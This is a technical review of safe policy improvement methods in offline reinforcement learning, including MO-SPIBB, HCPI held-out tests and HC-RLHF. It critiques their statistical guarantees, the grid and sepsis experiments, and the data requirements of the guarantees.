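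The proof uses the union bound, which adds up the chances of error. Each confidence bound is wrong with probability at most δ/2, so both are right with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and a large sample, moving each t-test from level 0.1 to 0.05 widens its bound by 28 per cent, which takes about 65 per cent more trajectories to offset. Adding a second signal requires far less extra data in MO-SPIBB, because its error function already has to cover every state-action pair.

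For a single candidate, dividing δ between the two tests is stricter than necessary. The hospital accepts a candidate only if it passes both tests, so a candidate that raises the cost would have to pass the cost test. The chance of that is at most the level of that test. The same reasoning applies to a candidate that lowers the reward. The hospital could therefore run both tests at the full level δ and still keep the chance of accepting an unsafe candidate at or below δ. It needs to divide δ only if it wants to rely on both bounds at once, for instance to report them.

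Another problem is that the thresholds μ_R and μ_C are estimates, but the proof treats them as the baseline's true returns. If the recorded patients happened to do badly, the reward threshold is too low and the test is too easy to pass. The 2019 framework suggests a remedy by defining harm as the difference between the new policy and the initial one. For a trajectory with weight w and return G, (w − 1) · G is an unbiased estimate of that difference. Testing its average against zero accounts for the uncertainty about both policies.

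### The t-test is less cautious about costs

Satija and colleagues use the t-test because a concentration inequality gave very conservative policies. They acknowledge that the test's assumption is "technically false" and that the failure rate could in theory exceed δ, but consider this unlikely in practice. Thomas and colleagues had found that a long upper tail makes the t-test cautious in small samples, but they were computing lower bounds on a reward. For an upper bound on a cost, a long upper tail makes the test less cautious.

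If each larger dose in the earlier two-dose example causes one hour of low glucose, the new policy's cost return is 1.2. When a sample contains no patient with two larger doses, the estimated cost and its spread are both too small, so the upper bound is too low. With an allowed error rate of 5 per cent, the t-test's upper bound falls below 1.2 in about 52 per cent of samples of ten patients and about 11 per cent of samples of 100. For a reward with the same numbers, the t-test's lower bound exceeds 1.2 in fewer than one in a thousand samples of ten patients.

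No patient here can have more than two hours of low glucose, so the hospital can avoid this by counting the hours without low glucose and computing a lower bound on those. The rare weight of 9 then multiplies zero, so the long tail disappears. Missing trajectories also become less dangerous, because they now make the policy look worse. The original HCPI rescales all returns to between 0 and 1, which has the same effect when the cost is written as a negative reward.

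In their main comparison, Satija and colleagues used a doubly robust estimator, which predicts returns with the estimated model and uses importance weights only to correct the prediction errors. This usually reduces the variance, but the errors can go in either direction, so it is harder to tell whether the t-test will be too cautious or too lenient.

### Ten mixtures and one test set

A test at level δ limits the error rate to δ for one policy. If a learner tests two policies on the same data and accepts either one that passes, the error rate can reach 2δ. Thomas and colleagues give this example to explain why HCPI evaluates only one candidate on the test set.

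Later versions relaxed this rule. Laroche and colleagues compared SPIBB with a version of HCPI that scored 11 mixtures of candidate and baseline on the held-out data, including the baseline itself, and returned the one with the highest lower bound. Satija and colleagues first find a candidate in the estimated model, using MO-SPIBB's advantage constraints without its budget. They then form ten mixtures of the candidate and the baseline, with baseline weights from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They run the safety test on all ten using the same held-out data and return the best mixture that passes, or the baseline if none does.

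The correction of δ accounts for the number of signals but not the number of mixtures, so the proof covers only one tested policy. With δ = 0.1 and two signals, each test runs at level 0.05. An unsafe mixture has to pass at least one test it should fail, so its chance of acceptance is at most 0.05. The procedure tests ten mixtures, and adding their error probabilities gives an upper bound of 0.5 on the chance of accepting an unsafe one, five times the stated δ. The real error rate is probably much lower, because neighbouring mixtures behave alike and tend to pass or fail together. In the synthetic experiments, it stayed below 0.1.

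There are several ways to repair this:

- Divide δ by ten as well, which makes every test stricter.
- Choose the mixture on separate data. The original HCPI does this within its training set, and Theocharous and colleagues keep a validation set for choosing among policies and a third set for the final evaluation.
- Test the mixtures in a fixed order, starting with the one closest to the baseline, and stop at the first failure. To accept any unsafe mixture, the learner would first have to pass the earliest unsafe one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most δ.

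The fixed order works best when the test uses the differences (w − 1) · G. A mixture close to the baseline has only a small gain, which the variation between patients would hide in a test of raw returns. With the differences, the noise shrinks roughly in proportion to the gain as the mixture gets closer to the baseline.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, also search from cautious to aggressive policies. They start with a known safe policy and an optimised one, and cap the ratio between the deployed policy's probability of taking any action and the safe policy's. They raise this cap as long as every policy tried so far keeps the estimated loss within a user-set tolerance. They warn that if one instead estimates every candidate's risk and picks the most aggressive one that looks safe, the choice favours candidates whose risk is underestimated.

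Their guarantee limits the expected loss, averaged over possible datasets, whereas HCPI limits the probability of accepting a bad policy. Their guarantee also assumes that the procedure is stable, meaning that replacing one record changes the result only slightly. The method controls a single loss and does not guarantee any reward. In experiments on designing biological molecules, moderate risk limits improved performance because the learner wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible designs.

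### Testing before every update

Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use the test inside a learning loop. In each round, they collect new trajectories with the current policy, split the data, and train a candidate policy on one part. On the other part, they compute an upper bound for each of k safety costs at level δ/k, but they do not test the reward. The candidate replaces the current policy only if every bound is below its threshold, which is either a fixed limit or the current policy's estimated cost.

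The new data make this different from learning from a fixed dataset. The learner only has to compare each candidate with a recent policy, which keeps the importance weights moderate, and if a candidate fails a test, the learner can gather more data before the next one.

The loop also creates multiple-testing problems. If a candidate fails, the algorithm trains it further and tests it again on the same held-out data, up to a set number of times. The correction δ/k accounts for the multiple costs but not for these repeated tests. Errors also accumulate over rounds. The 2015 HCPI paper put the probability of at least one unsafe policy over multiple rounds at no more than 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to δ times the number of rounds. For ten rounds at δ = 0.05, the corrected bound is 50 per cent.

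Berducci and Grosu tried the method on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole near a target position, with δ = 0.05 and five runs per setting. With a well-chosen learning rate, ordinary policy-gradient training reached the best return faster than the tested version. With a rate ten times as high, its cost varied widely from one update to the next, while the tested version's cost fell steadily with only small fluctuations. These results are encouraging, but five runs are too few to show whether the error rate is below 5 per cent. The bounds also apply the t-test directly to weighted costs, for which it tends to be too lenient.

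### Language models with separate reward and cost models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian test to language models. People compare pairs of responses, once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness. A reward model learns from the helpfulness judgements, and a cost model learns from the harmfulness judgements. HC-RLHF, the paper's method, trains the language model to maximise the reward score while keeping the average cost score below a threshold τ. During training it adds a safety margin to the estimated cost, so that the trained model is more likely to pass the final test.

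That test is a t-test on held-out prompts. It doesn't need importance sampling, because the trained model can write new responses to these prompts and the cost model can score them. A hospital has no comparable way to estimate how a patient would react to an untried dose.

In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.1, the method never returned an unsafe model. With no failures in 30 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 9.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, just under the 10 per cent that δ allows. Every candidate passed the test, so these trials provide no evidence of how well the test rejects unsafe candidates.

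Chittepu and colleagues also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that has the same two kinds of model but no held-out test. They used a model of 3 billion parameters and reserved 4,000 examples for the safety test:

| Threshold τ on the average cost score | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | met | met | met | exceeded | exceeded |
| HC-RLHF | met | met | met | met | met |

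Each entry comes from a single trial. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 new prompts, it rated HC-RLHF's more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30, with 15 ties. It rated HC-RLHF's more harmless in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, with 25 ties. HC-RLHF's stricter constraint therefore did not make its responses less helpful in this comparison.

The guarantee covers only the cost that the cost model assigns, so the test can't detect kinds of harm that the cost model doesn't score. It is not a joint guarantee on reward and cost, so the new model could be less helpful than the old one. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a 2026 follow-up called RAD replaces the limit on the average cost with a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

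### Assumptions compared with SPIBB

A held-out test and SPIBB need different things from the data:

| | SPIBB and MO-SPIBB | Held-out test with importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| States | a finite number | any, including continuous measurements |
| Markov property | required | not required |
| Baseline's action probabilities | known, or estimated for SPIBB at the price of a weaker guarantee | known |
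| What makes the data insufficient | many states and actions | long trajectories and large changes of policy |
| What the guarantee covers | every policy that meets the constraints | the one policy tested |

Errors in the baseline's probabilities matter more in importance sampling than in SPIBB because the weights divide by those probabilities at every step. Simão and colleagues were able to account for an estimated baseline by adding a term to SPIBB's bound. In importance sampling, estimating a dose's probability as 0.22 when it is 0.2 makes the ratio for that dose 9 per cent too small. If a patient receives the dose 24 times in a row, the weight is too small by a factor of almost ten.

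Information missing from the records causes problems only if the baseline used it, and clinicians do use such information. If they give larger doses to patients who look robust without recording that impression, the recorded states do not determine the true dosing probabilities, and the weights are wrong no matter how many records there are.

The two approaches can also be combined. A hospital could run MO-SPIBB on the training set and submit the resulting policy as the only candidate for the held-out test. The test's guarantee does not depend on how the candidate was produced, so it would hold despite the gap in MO-SPIBB's proof. MO-SPIBB's budget would also keep the candidate close to the baseline wherever records are few, which limits the importance weights. However, holding out data leaves MO-SPIBB with less to learn from, so it can change the baseline less.

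## What did the experiments with reward and cost find?

Satija and colleagues tested MO-SPIBB and the held-out test on simulated grids, where they could calculate every policy's true return and cost return, and on hospital records of sepsis patients, where they could only estimate them. The grid study is good evidence that the two methods rarely make either reward or cost worse. The sepsis study is much weaker evidence because its cost does not measure harm and most of its large gains are not believable.

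### A grid with pits

The learner starts in one corner of a ten-by-ten grid and has to reach the opposite corner. Each square is a pit with probability 0.3. A move either succeeds or leaves the learner where it is. The chance of success is drawn at random for each square and direction. The reward is 1,000 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. Each action taken in a pit has a cost of 1. The discount factor is 0.99, and a run lasts at most 200 steps.

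For each grid, Satija and colleagues computed the best policy with a cost return of at most 2. They built the baseline by mixing this policy with uniformly random moves, giving the policy a weight of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9. The datasets contained 10, 50, 500 or 2,000 trajectories. Ten trajectories contain at most 2,000 records for 400 state-action pairs, an average of at most five per pair.

They compared four methods:

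- the plain weighted sum, which looks for the policy with the best weighted total in the estimated model;
- the weighted sum with advantage constraints, which is MO-SPIBB without its budget;
- MO-SPIBB, with budgets ε of 0.01, 0.1 and 1;
- the held-out test, which mixes the second method's policy with the baseline and accepts a mixture only if it passes a t-test on each signal.

Each preference weight was 0 or 1. Each of the 12 combinations of weights and baseline quality was tested on 100 random grids, giving 1,200 runs for every dataset size. A run counted as a failure if the new policy took longer to reach the goal or stepped into more pits than the baseline did. The allowed failure rate, δ, was 0.1.

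Satija and colleagues present the results mainly as graphs, which show these patterns:

| Method | Failure rate | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | high | still high |
| Weighted sum with advantage constraints | high with few trajectories | falls |
| MO-SPIBB | below 0.1 | stays below 0.1, and the improvement grows |
| Held-out test | below 0.1 | stays below 0.1, and the improvement grows |

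The plain weighted sum fails even with plenty of data because it lets a gain on one signal offset a loss on the other. With equal weights, a delay of one step on the way to the goal lowers the sum by roughly ten points, mostly because the reward of 1,000 is discounted further, while a step in a pit lowers it by one point. The learner therefore gains by walking through several pits to save one step. The advantage constraints rule this out, but the advantages are unreliable when there are few records. On one grid examined more closely, the method with advantage constraints failed more often when the baseline was good, since a good baseline is easier to make worse.

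A larger budget made MO-SPIBB fail more often, as one would expect, since it lets the learner move more probability between actions. In a grid with 100 squares, the error function e is about 1.25 for a state-action pair with 100 records. Between two actions with that many records, the learner can move a probability of only 0.004 with a budget of 0.01, 0.04 with a budget of 0.1, and 0.4 with a budget of 1.

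### How far the grid results can be trusted

These averages are precise, because with 1,200 runs chance alone would typically move a failure rate of 10 per cent by less than one percentage point either way. The rate could still be above 10 per cent for some combinations of weights and baseline quality. The rates for individual combinations are less precise, because each combination has only 100 runs for each dataset size.

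The low failure rates are an empirical result that the safety theorem does not guarantee. With V_max = 1,000 and a budget of 0.01, the theorem only limits the loss in return to 1,000, which is more than the difference between the best and worst possible runs.

The baselines may also have made the task easier. They differ from a good policy only in their random moves, which waste time and lead into pits, so removing some of those moves tends to improve both reward and cost. If an organisation's existing policy already balanced reward against cost, the learner would have fewer changes available that improve both.

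In a second set of runs, Satija and colleagues tuned the settings for each combination of weights and baseline quality. They tried every setting on one extra grid and discarded those that produced a policy worse than the baseline. Of the rest, they kept the setting with the largest improvement and used it on the 100 test grids. They tried eight budgets for MO-SPIBB, from 0.0001 to 5, and five importance-sampling estimators for the held-out test. After tuning, MO-SPIBB improved on the baseline more than the held-out test did with the same amount of data, and its failure rate stayed below 0.1.

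A user with only batch data cannot tune the budget this way, just as they cannot tune SPIBB's threshold, because the true returns are unknown. A hospital could build a simulator from its records, but the simulator would have the same errors as the estimated model. The runs with fixed settings are a better guide to what such a user can expect, although the user cannot tell from them which budget to choose.

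### A method for fixed limits, and more than two signals

Satija and colleagues also tested a method that Hoang Le, Cameron Voloshin and Yisong Yue published in 2019 for learning from fixed data under cost limits. It adds each constraint to the objective with a multiplier, then raises the multipliers of constraints that the current policy violates. It failed often on the grids, especially with few trajectories. No combination of settings gave it a low failure rate on small datasets, even when the optimisation had converged.

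Satija and colleagues blame the assumption behind the guarantee for Le and colleagues' method. The assumption limits how far a policy's visits to states and actions can exceed their share of the data, and with few trajectories there may be no useful limit. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Le and colleagues did not design their method to keep performance above a baseline with a chosen probability. It still shows that enforcing constraints on estimated values is not enough when the estimates are poor.

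To test more signals, the researchers added more kinds of pit, each with its own cost, and set every cost's preference weight to zero. They used only ten random grids. With up to 17 signals, MO-SPIBB could still improve on the baseline and keep its failure rate below 0.1 for at least one of the budgets they tried. With more than 17, both MO-SPIBB and the held-out test became very conservative, and returning the baseline was usually the best choice.

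It is surprising that the method worked with 17 signals, since four actions leave only three independent ways to shift probability. The random moves in the baseline probably explain this too, because removing them can reduce visits to many kinds of pit at once.

### Sepsis treatment from hospital records

The second study used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Sepsis patients receive intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, and the policy chooses the dose of each. Each treatment has five dose levels, so there are 25 possible actions. Satija and colleagues divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps and summarised the patient's condition with 48 variables. A clustering algorithm sorted the conditions into 750 states.

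Of the 20,954 patients, 2,888 died. The reward is again 100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, and every rarely used treatment has a cost of 10. The researchers split the patients at random ten times, using 70 per cent for training, 10 per cent for choosing settings and 20 per cent for final evaluation.

The table gives survival return first and cost return second, estimated with a doubly robust estimator. The clinicians scored 64.78 and 13.58.

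| Weights on survival and cost | Plain weighted sum | With advantage constraints | MO-SPIBB | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 97.68 / 27.64 | 91.62 / 15.18 | 66.11 / 13.42 | 65.95 / 13.37 |
| 1 and 1 | 87.17 / 2.41 | 86.77 / 2.53 | 86.77 / 2.53 | 86.37 / 2.58 |
| 0 and 1 | 58.27 / 0.04 | 76.05 / 0.07 | 76.07 / 0.07 | 76.54 / 0.09 |
| 0 and 0 | −89.39 / 22.99 | 60.27 / 18.40 | 67.73 / 13.24 | 65.95 / 13.37 |

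By these estimates, of the four methods, only MO-SPIBB and the held-out test did at least as well as the clinicians on both signals for every choice of weights. When both weights were zero, all policies scored the same under the plain weighted sum, so that method returned an arbitrary one with a terrible survival score. MO-SPIBB's constraints kept it from choosing such a policy.

The third row gives the strongest evidence for using separate constraints. A learner whose only objective was to avoid rare treatments lowered survival to 58.27. Adding the advantage constraints raised survival to 76.05 with almost no increase in cost.

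With equal weights, however, the plain weighted sum scored slightly better than MO-SPIBB on both signals. Satija and colleagues call this a rare case in which the weights happen to suit every method, and the grid results support this explanation. But MO-SPIBB's most impressive result in the sepsis study therefore does not show that the method has any advantage.

### The budget and the held-out test were often idle

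In the equal-weights row, MO-SPIBB's scores are identical to those of the method without a budget, including the spread across the ten splits. A more detailed table in the paper shows that these scores come from budgets of 10 or more, which are too large to restrict the policy. The third row's scores also match those for a budget of 10. In both rows where MO-SPIBB moved furthest from the clinicians, the advantage constraints and the cost weight produced the difference, and baseline bootstrapping contributed almost nothing.

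The budget did matter in the survival-only row:

| Budget ε | Survival return | Cost return, doubly robust | Cost return, weighted doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the clinicians' policy) | 64.78 | 13.58 | 13.58 |
| 0.01 | 66.11 | 13.42 | 13.46 |
| 0.1 | 73.70 | 12.30 | 13.80 |
| 0.5 | 78.19 | 16.21 | 13.10 |
| 1 | 84.03 | 15.54 | 12.17 |
| no limit | 91.62 | 15.18 | 13.56 |

The survival figures come from the doubly robust estimator. The weighted version divides by the sum of the importance weights, which usually makes the estimate more stable. At a budget of 0.1, the doubly robust estimator puts the cost below the clinicians' 13.58, while the weighted version puts it above. At 0.5, only the weighted version puts it below. The budget of 0.01 is the only one where both estimates are clearly below the clinicians' cost, and the estimated gain in survival return there is just 1.33. The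 researchers also fixed δ at 1 for MO-SPIBB, so the method gave no meaningful probabilistic guarantee that its policies were safe.

The held-out test's scores have zero spread across the ten random splits, although the clinicians' own survival score varies by 0.90, so the held-out scores probably come from a single split. Elsewhere in the paper, Satija and colleagues give the clinicians' survival score on a test set as 65.95, the same as the held-out method's score in the first and last rows. In those rows, the method almost certainly rejected every candidate and returned the clinicians' policy. That is safe, but the apparent gain from 64.78 to 65.95 is then only a difference between groups of patients.

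### A cost that counts rare treatments

The cost in this study measures how well the data cover a treatment, not side effects, organ damage or any other effect on the patient. A harmful treatment can therefore have no cost if it is common in the data, and the right treatment can have a high cost if it is rare.

This choice also makes it hard to tell what the cost signal adds, because SPIBB already restricts actions with few records and the cost penalises actions with fewer than ten. A weighted sum of survival and this cost works much like RaMDP, the single-reward method that subtracts a penalty for rarely tried actions. That probably explains why the weighted sum did so well with equal weights. A cost unrelated to record counts, such as kidney injury, would have been a stricter test.

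Satija and colleagues argue that using a separate cost is better than the simpler option of deleting rare treatments from the data. When they deleted every state-action pair with fewer than 100 records, the policy that optimised survival alone scored 11.26, while their own approach scored 86.75. The rare records therefore contain useful information. But the threshold of 100 is ten times the one in the main experiment, and both scores are again estimates.

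They also counted how often each policy recommended vasopressors in the 722 of 750 states where clinicians usually gave none.

| Policy | States with vasopressors, out of 722 | Of these, large doses |
|---|---|---|
| Survival only, no constraints | 562 | 295 |
| MO-SPIBB, equal weights | 93 | 47 |
| MO-SPIBB, cost only | 134 | 70 |

Earlier work had found that learned sepsis policies recommend implausibly aggressive treatment, and these counts show the same problem in the survival-only policy. On average, clinicians had chosen its recommended treatments only 3 per cent of the time in the same states, compared with 25 per cent for MO-SPIBB with equal weights. But both MO-SPIBB policies had a positive weight on avoiding rare treatments, so they would have been less aggressive even without the safety constraints. The natural comparison is with the plain weighted sum with equal weights, but the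 paper gives no count for it.

Giving fewer vasopressors is not always safer either. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) describe how a model trained on hospital records can learn to withhold them. Clinicians sometimes withdraw vasopressors because a dying patient has moved to comfort care. The records do not mark these cases, so treatment appears to decrease as patients get sicker. A rare-treatment cost would not flag this pattern if withdrawal is common in the data, and a comparison with the clinicians' policy would count it as normal practice.

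Ren and Liao trained two models on MIMIC-III and artificially raised the patients' lactate, a blood marker of shock. One model, which had learned to imitate clinicians, cut its combined dose of fluids and vasopressors by about 15 per cent at moderate to high lactate levels. The other, which did not see past treatments, raised the dose by about 10 per cent, in line with treatment guidelines. The standard evaluation gave the first model the higher value, 65.29 against 63.43. Changing lactate while holding everything else fixed creates patients who may not exist, but the evaluation still did not detect that the first model's dose moved in the wrong direction.

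### The survival scores imply almost no deaths

The survival scores are easier to judge against the death rate. In the records, 13.8 per cent of patients died, which would give the clinicians a survival return of about 72.4 without discounting. The reported return is 64.78, about a tenth lower, because the reward comes at the end of the stay, so it is discounted. If every patient had survived and stays had been just as long, the return would have been about 89.

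The survival-only policy's 97.68 and the 91.62 for the method with advantage constraints are both above that ceiling. A value of 97.68 would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care after two or three four-hour steps, but the survivors in the records stayed 56.6 hours on average.

MO-SPIBB's score of 86.77 with equal weights is just below it. On the same assumptions, that score implies a death rate of about 1.5 per cent, roughly a ninth of the clinicians' rate, from changing only fluids and vasopressors. The cautious policy with a budget of 0.01 implies a fall in the death rate from 13.8 to about 13.0 per cent, which is at least conceivable. The arbitrary policy's score of −89.39 implies that nearly all patients die, although most of these patients actually survived.

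*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) gives another reason to doubt the large effects, such as a policy preventing nearly nine deaths in ten. In its preliminary results, adding clinicians' actions to models that predict how the severity of sepsis changes did not significantly improve the predictions. Clinicians may treat similar patients so much alike that the records can't show what the treatments do.

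### Why off-policy evaluation can be wrong

Off-policy evaluation means estimating a policy's return from records that another policy produced. The doubly robust estimator can correct its model's predictions only if enough patients received the treatments that the new policy would choose.

In the sepsis study, few patients' treatments kept matching the policy being evaluated. As a rough guide, if a clinician had a 25 per cent chance at each step of choosing the treatment that MO-SPIBB's equal-weights policy recommends, about four of the roughly 4,190 patients in a test set would still match the policy after five steps, or 20 hours. For later steps, the estimate is almost entirely the model's prediction, and if that prediction is too optimistic, there are too few matching records to correct it much.

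Researchers measure this problem with the effective sample size. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compute it from the trajectory weights w as

( Σ w )² / Σ w².

If all weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of patients. In the earlier example with two insulin doses, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 4, so 100 patients give an effective sample size of about 25. Satija and colleagues do not report this figure for their sepsis policies. The policy with a budget of 0.01 stays close to the clinicians' decisions, so its effective sample size should be much larger than the others', and its small gain is the most credible in the study.

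*EHR-MPC* (2026), which treats sepsis patients in a learned simulator, argues that simulation and importance sampling together give stronger evidence than either alone. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, regards agreement between estimators only as a diagnostic, because different estimators can share the same false assumptions. The sepsis study supports Zhao, since its two estimators gave the survival-only policy similar but implausible values of 97.68 and 97.58.

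One shared assumption is that the recorded state contains everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. A 2026 clinical review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, calls this "rarely true". A budget based on record counts does not remove the error that arises when the assumption fails. Zhao writes that an algorithm's conservatism is evidence about its statistical behaviour and does not certify clinical safety.

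### Later tests of such evaluations

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, shows how fragile a positive result can be. The study used a Korean registry of stroke patients to evaluate policies for choosing drugs against blood clots. Its main estimator was fitted Q-evaluation, which learns a policy's action-values from the records without importance weights. Importance sampling had an effective sample size of about 94 patients, or 0.21 per cent of the 44,894 in the data.

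With a reward based on the patient's disability after three months and a penalty for early deterioration, the learned policy seemed better than the physicians by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Rhee then subtracted from each outcome the result a model predicted from the patient's condition before treatment, and adjusted the early penalty the same way. The difference shrank to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). Estimates taken directly from the learning algorithm were far worse, at 5 to 131 times those from fitted Q-evaluation.

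Rhee concludes that the original reward mixed up how ill patients were with how well treatment worked. That may be only part of the explanation, because subtracting a prediction made before treatment lowers every policy's true return by the same amount and so cannot change the true difference between two policies. The adjusted reward also drops a penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery, which could change that difference. Either way, a highly significant gain depended on details of the reward that should have mattered little. The survival reward in the sepsis study has had no comparable check.

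The four-hour steps are another weak point. Sun and Tang list the MO-SPIBB study among the many sepsis papers that use them. They trained policies on MIMIC-III with steps of one, two, four and eight hours, and found that the choice affected both the policies and their estimated performance. With one fixed estimate of the clinicians' behaviour, steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall. But shorter steps mean more steps per stay, which makes the importance weights vary more.

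Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, used a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients, so they could compare such estimates with the returns that policies actually achieved. They trained three learning algorithms on data from the simulator and then tested the resulting policies on those patients. With data in four-hour steps, every policy did worse than the one that had produced the data. Fitted Q-evaluation on data in two- or four-hour steps predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as the policies achieved. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on data with the original timing.

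Long time steps can reverse cause and effect in the processed data. For example, a nurse may measure high glucose at ten o'clock and raise the insulin dose half an hour later. If both events fall into the same step, the data show the higher dose as a response to the previous step's glucose, and the high reading as a result of that dose. In real intensive-care records, Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70 per cent of the cases where an insulin change followed a reading within the same step. Glucose responds quickly to insulin, so the damage may be smaller in sepsis. Frost and colleagues did not test SPIBB or any other method that plans with an estimated model.

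Satija and colleagues warn that their estimates do not show that the policies are ready for use in intensive care. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 and found that 45 also relied only on historical data, while three tested their policies prospectively on people.

No independent replication of the grid or sepsis experiments appears to exist, although the MO-SPIBB code is public. Researchers could now run a better sepsis test without involving patients by using the simulator from *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024). It is built from intensive-care data and has a finite set of states and actions, as SPIBB requires. Researchers could draw many datasets from it, run MO-SPIBB on each and count the true failures, as in the grid experiments. Philip Thomas also co-authored the MO-SPIBB paper. Choudhary and colleagues stress that results from the simulator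 should not guide medical practice.

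## How much data do the guarantees need?

Most of the budgets in the MO-SPIBB experiments were so large that the theorem permits any loss. The theorems become informative with enough data, and their formulas give the amount needed.

In an environment with 100 states and four actions, the size of the MO-SPIBB grid, the error function for transition probabilities at δ = 0.1 is about √(157 / N), where N is the number of records of a state-action pair. The function is above 2, and so gives no information, until a pair has 40 records. It falls to 1 at 157 records and to 0.1 at about 15,700.

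The sepsis data do not reach even the first of these thresholds. With 750 states and 25 treatments, the function drops below 2 only at 267 records. Satija and colleagues report that the treatment clinicians chose most often in a state had 138 records on average. In a typical state, the bound therefore gives no information about the effects of even the most common treatment.

### The threshold that SPIBB's theorem requires

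A useful guarantee needs a much smaller error, because the theorem multiplies it by 4 V_max / (1 − γ). Setting the predicted improvement to zero, since nobody knows it in advance, and solving the theorem for the threshold gives

N∧ = ( 32 V_max² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²) ) · log( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ).

The data requirement depends on ζ and V_max only through their ratio, because it cannot depend on the unit used to measure reward. Two later papers misprint the formula in ways that break this rule. Scholl and colleagues omit the square on V_max, and Engelen and colleagues omit the square on ζ. In the appendix of Laroche and colleagues, the last line of the proof drops a factor of 2 inside the logarithm, which would change the threshold by less than 1 per cent.

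For the 100-state example, the logarithm is 78.3, of which 69.3 comes from the factor 2^|S|. With γ = 0.95 and a permitted loss of 10 per cent of V_max, the threshold is 32 × 78.3 / (0.1² × 0.05²), or about 100 million records. The learner needs that many records for each state-action pair it changes. If the baseline takes an action 1 per cent of the time in some state, collecting enough records of that action requires about 10 billion visits to the state.

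| Setting | Records per pair |
|---|---|
| 100 states, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1, loss of 10% of V_max | 100 million |
| the same with δ = 0.001 | 106 million |
| the same with a loss of 50% of V_max | 4 million |
| the same with γ = 0.99 | 2.5 billion |
| the same with 1,000 states | 900 million |

Extra certainty is cheap, while a smaller margin or a longer horizon is very expensive.

This threshold could be lowered without changing the algorithm. If the lemma in SPIBB's proof holds with half its stated error, as Laroche and colleagues suspect, the threshold falls to 25 million. In a process that never ends and has no negative rewards, subtracting a constant from every reward can halve V_max without changing the comparison between policies, which cuts the threshold by another factor of four. A large predicted improvement would also help. None of these brings the threshold close to those used in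 the experiments, which ranged from 5 to 20 in the gridworld.

In that gridworld, with 25 states and a highest possible return of 1, a threshold of 20 gives a permitted loss of about 126 before subtracting the predicted improvement. The baseline's return is 0.4, so the actual loss cannot exceed 0.4. The threshold would have to be about 2 million to bring the permitted loss down to that level.

### The budget that MO-SPIBB's theorem requires

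MO-SPIBB's proposition allows a loss of up to ε V_max / (1 − γ) on each signal. If returns range from −V_max to V_max, the largest possible loss is 2 V_max, so the bound is informative only for ε below 2(1 − γ), which is 0.02 when γ = 0.99. A cost return cannot be negative, so it can rise by at most V_max, and the bound for costs is informative only for ε below 1 − γ, or 0.01 for the same γ.

In the grid with pits, an action in a pit costs 1, which makes V_max for the cost equal to 100. The budgets that Satija and colleagues tried then permit these increases:

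| Budget ε | Permitted loss, as a multiple of V_max | Permitted rise in discounted pit steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

A run of 200 steps contains at most 87 discounted pit steps. The main experiments used the last three budgets, none of which rules out any rise in cost. The search for tuned settings included the first two, and the runs with more than two signals also included 0.001. (Strictly, these figures belong to the repaired version of the algorithm, since the published one lacks a valid proof.)

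A budget of 0.001 gives a respectable guarantee but leaves the learner almost no freedom to change the policy. Between two actions with 10,000 records each, the learner can move a probability of 0.004. Switching completely from one action to the other would take about 630 million records of each. SPIBB needs 2.5 billion for the same margin and discount factor, and the budget permits small changes with far less data. With realistic data, the guaranteed policy differs only very slightly from the baseline.

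### A test with meaningful bounds

Unusually, Scholl and colleagues ran the algorithms with settings that make the bounds meaningful. They used Wet Chicken, the river task with 25 positions and five actions, with a baseline that acts at random 20 per cent of the time and has a return of 29.5. They allowed a loss of up to 8, so the guaranteed return is 21.5.

They calculated a threshold of 1,832,114 records per pair for SPIBB and left it out of the test because it would return the baseline unless there were far more than 10 million records in total. Their figure matches the formula with δ = 0.95, but they state δ = 0.05, which gives a threshold of about 2.07 million and strengthens their reason for leaving SPIBB out.

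That left DUIPI, which penalises actions whose estimated value has a high variance, and Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, the repaired soft algorithm. Scholl and colleagues ran the repaired algorithm with two error functions, one from Hoeffding's inequality and one that accounts for the variance of the returns. They chose settings for which the bounds should hold in at least 99 per cent of runs. The table shows the average return in the worst 1 per cent of 10,000 runs; the best possible policy has a return of 43.1.

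| Records | Repaired algorithm, Hoeffding | Repaired algorithm, variance-based | DUIPI | DUIPI's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
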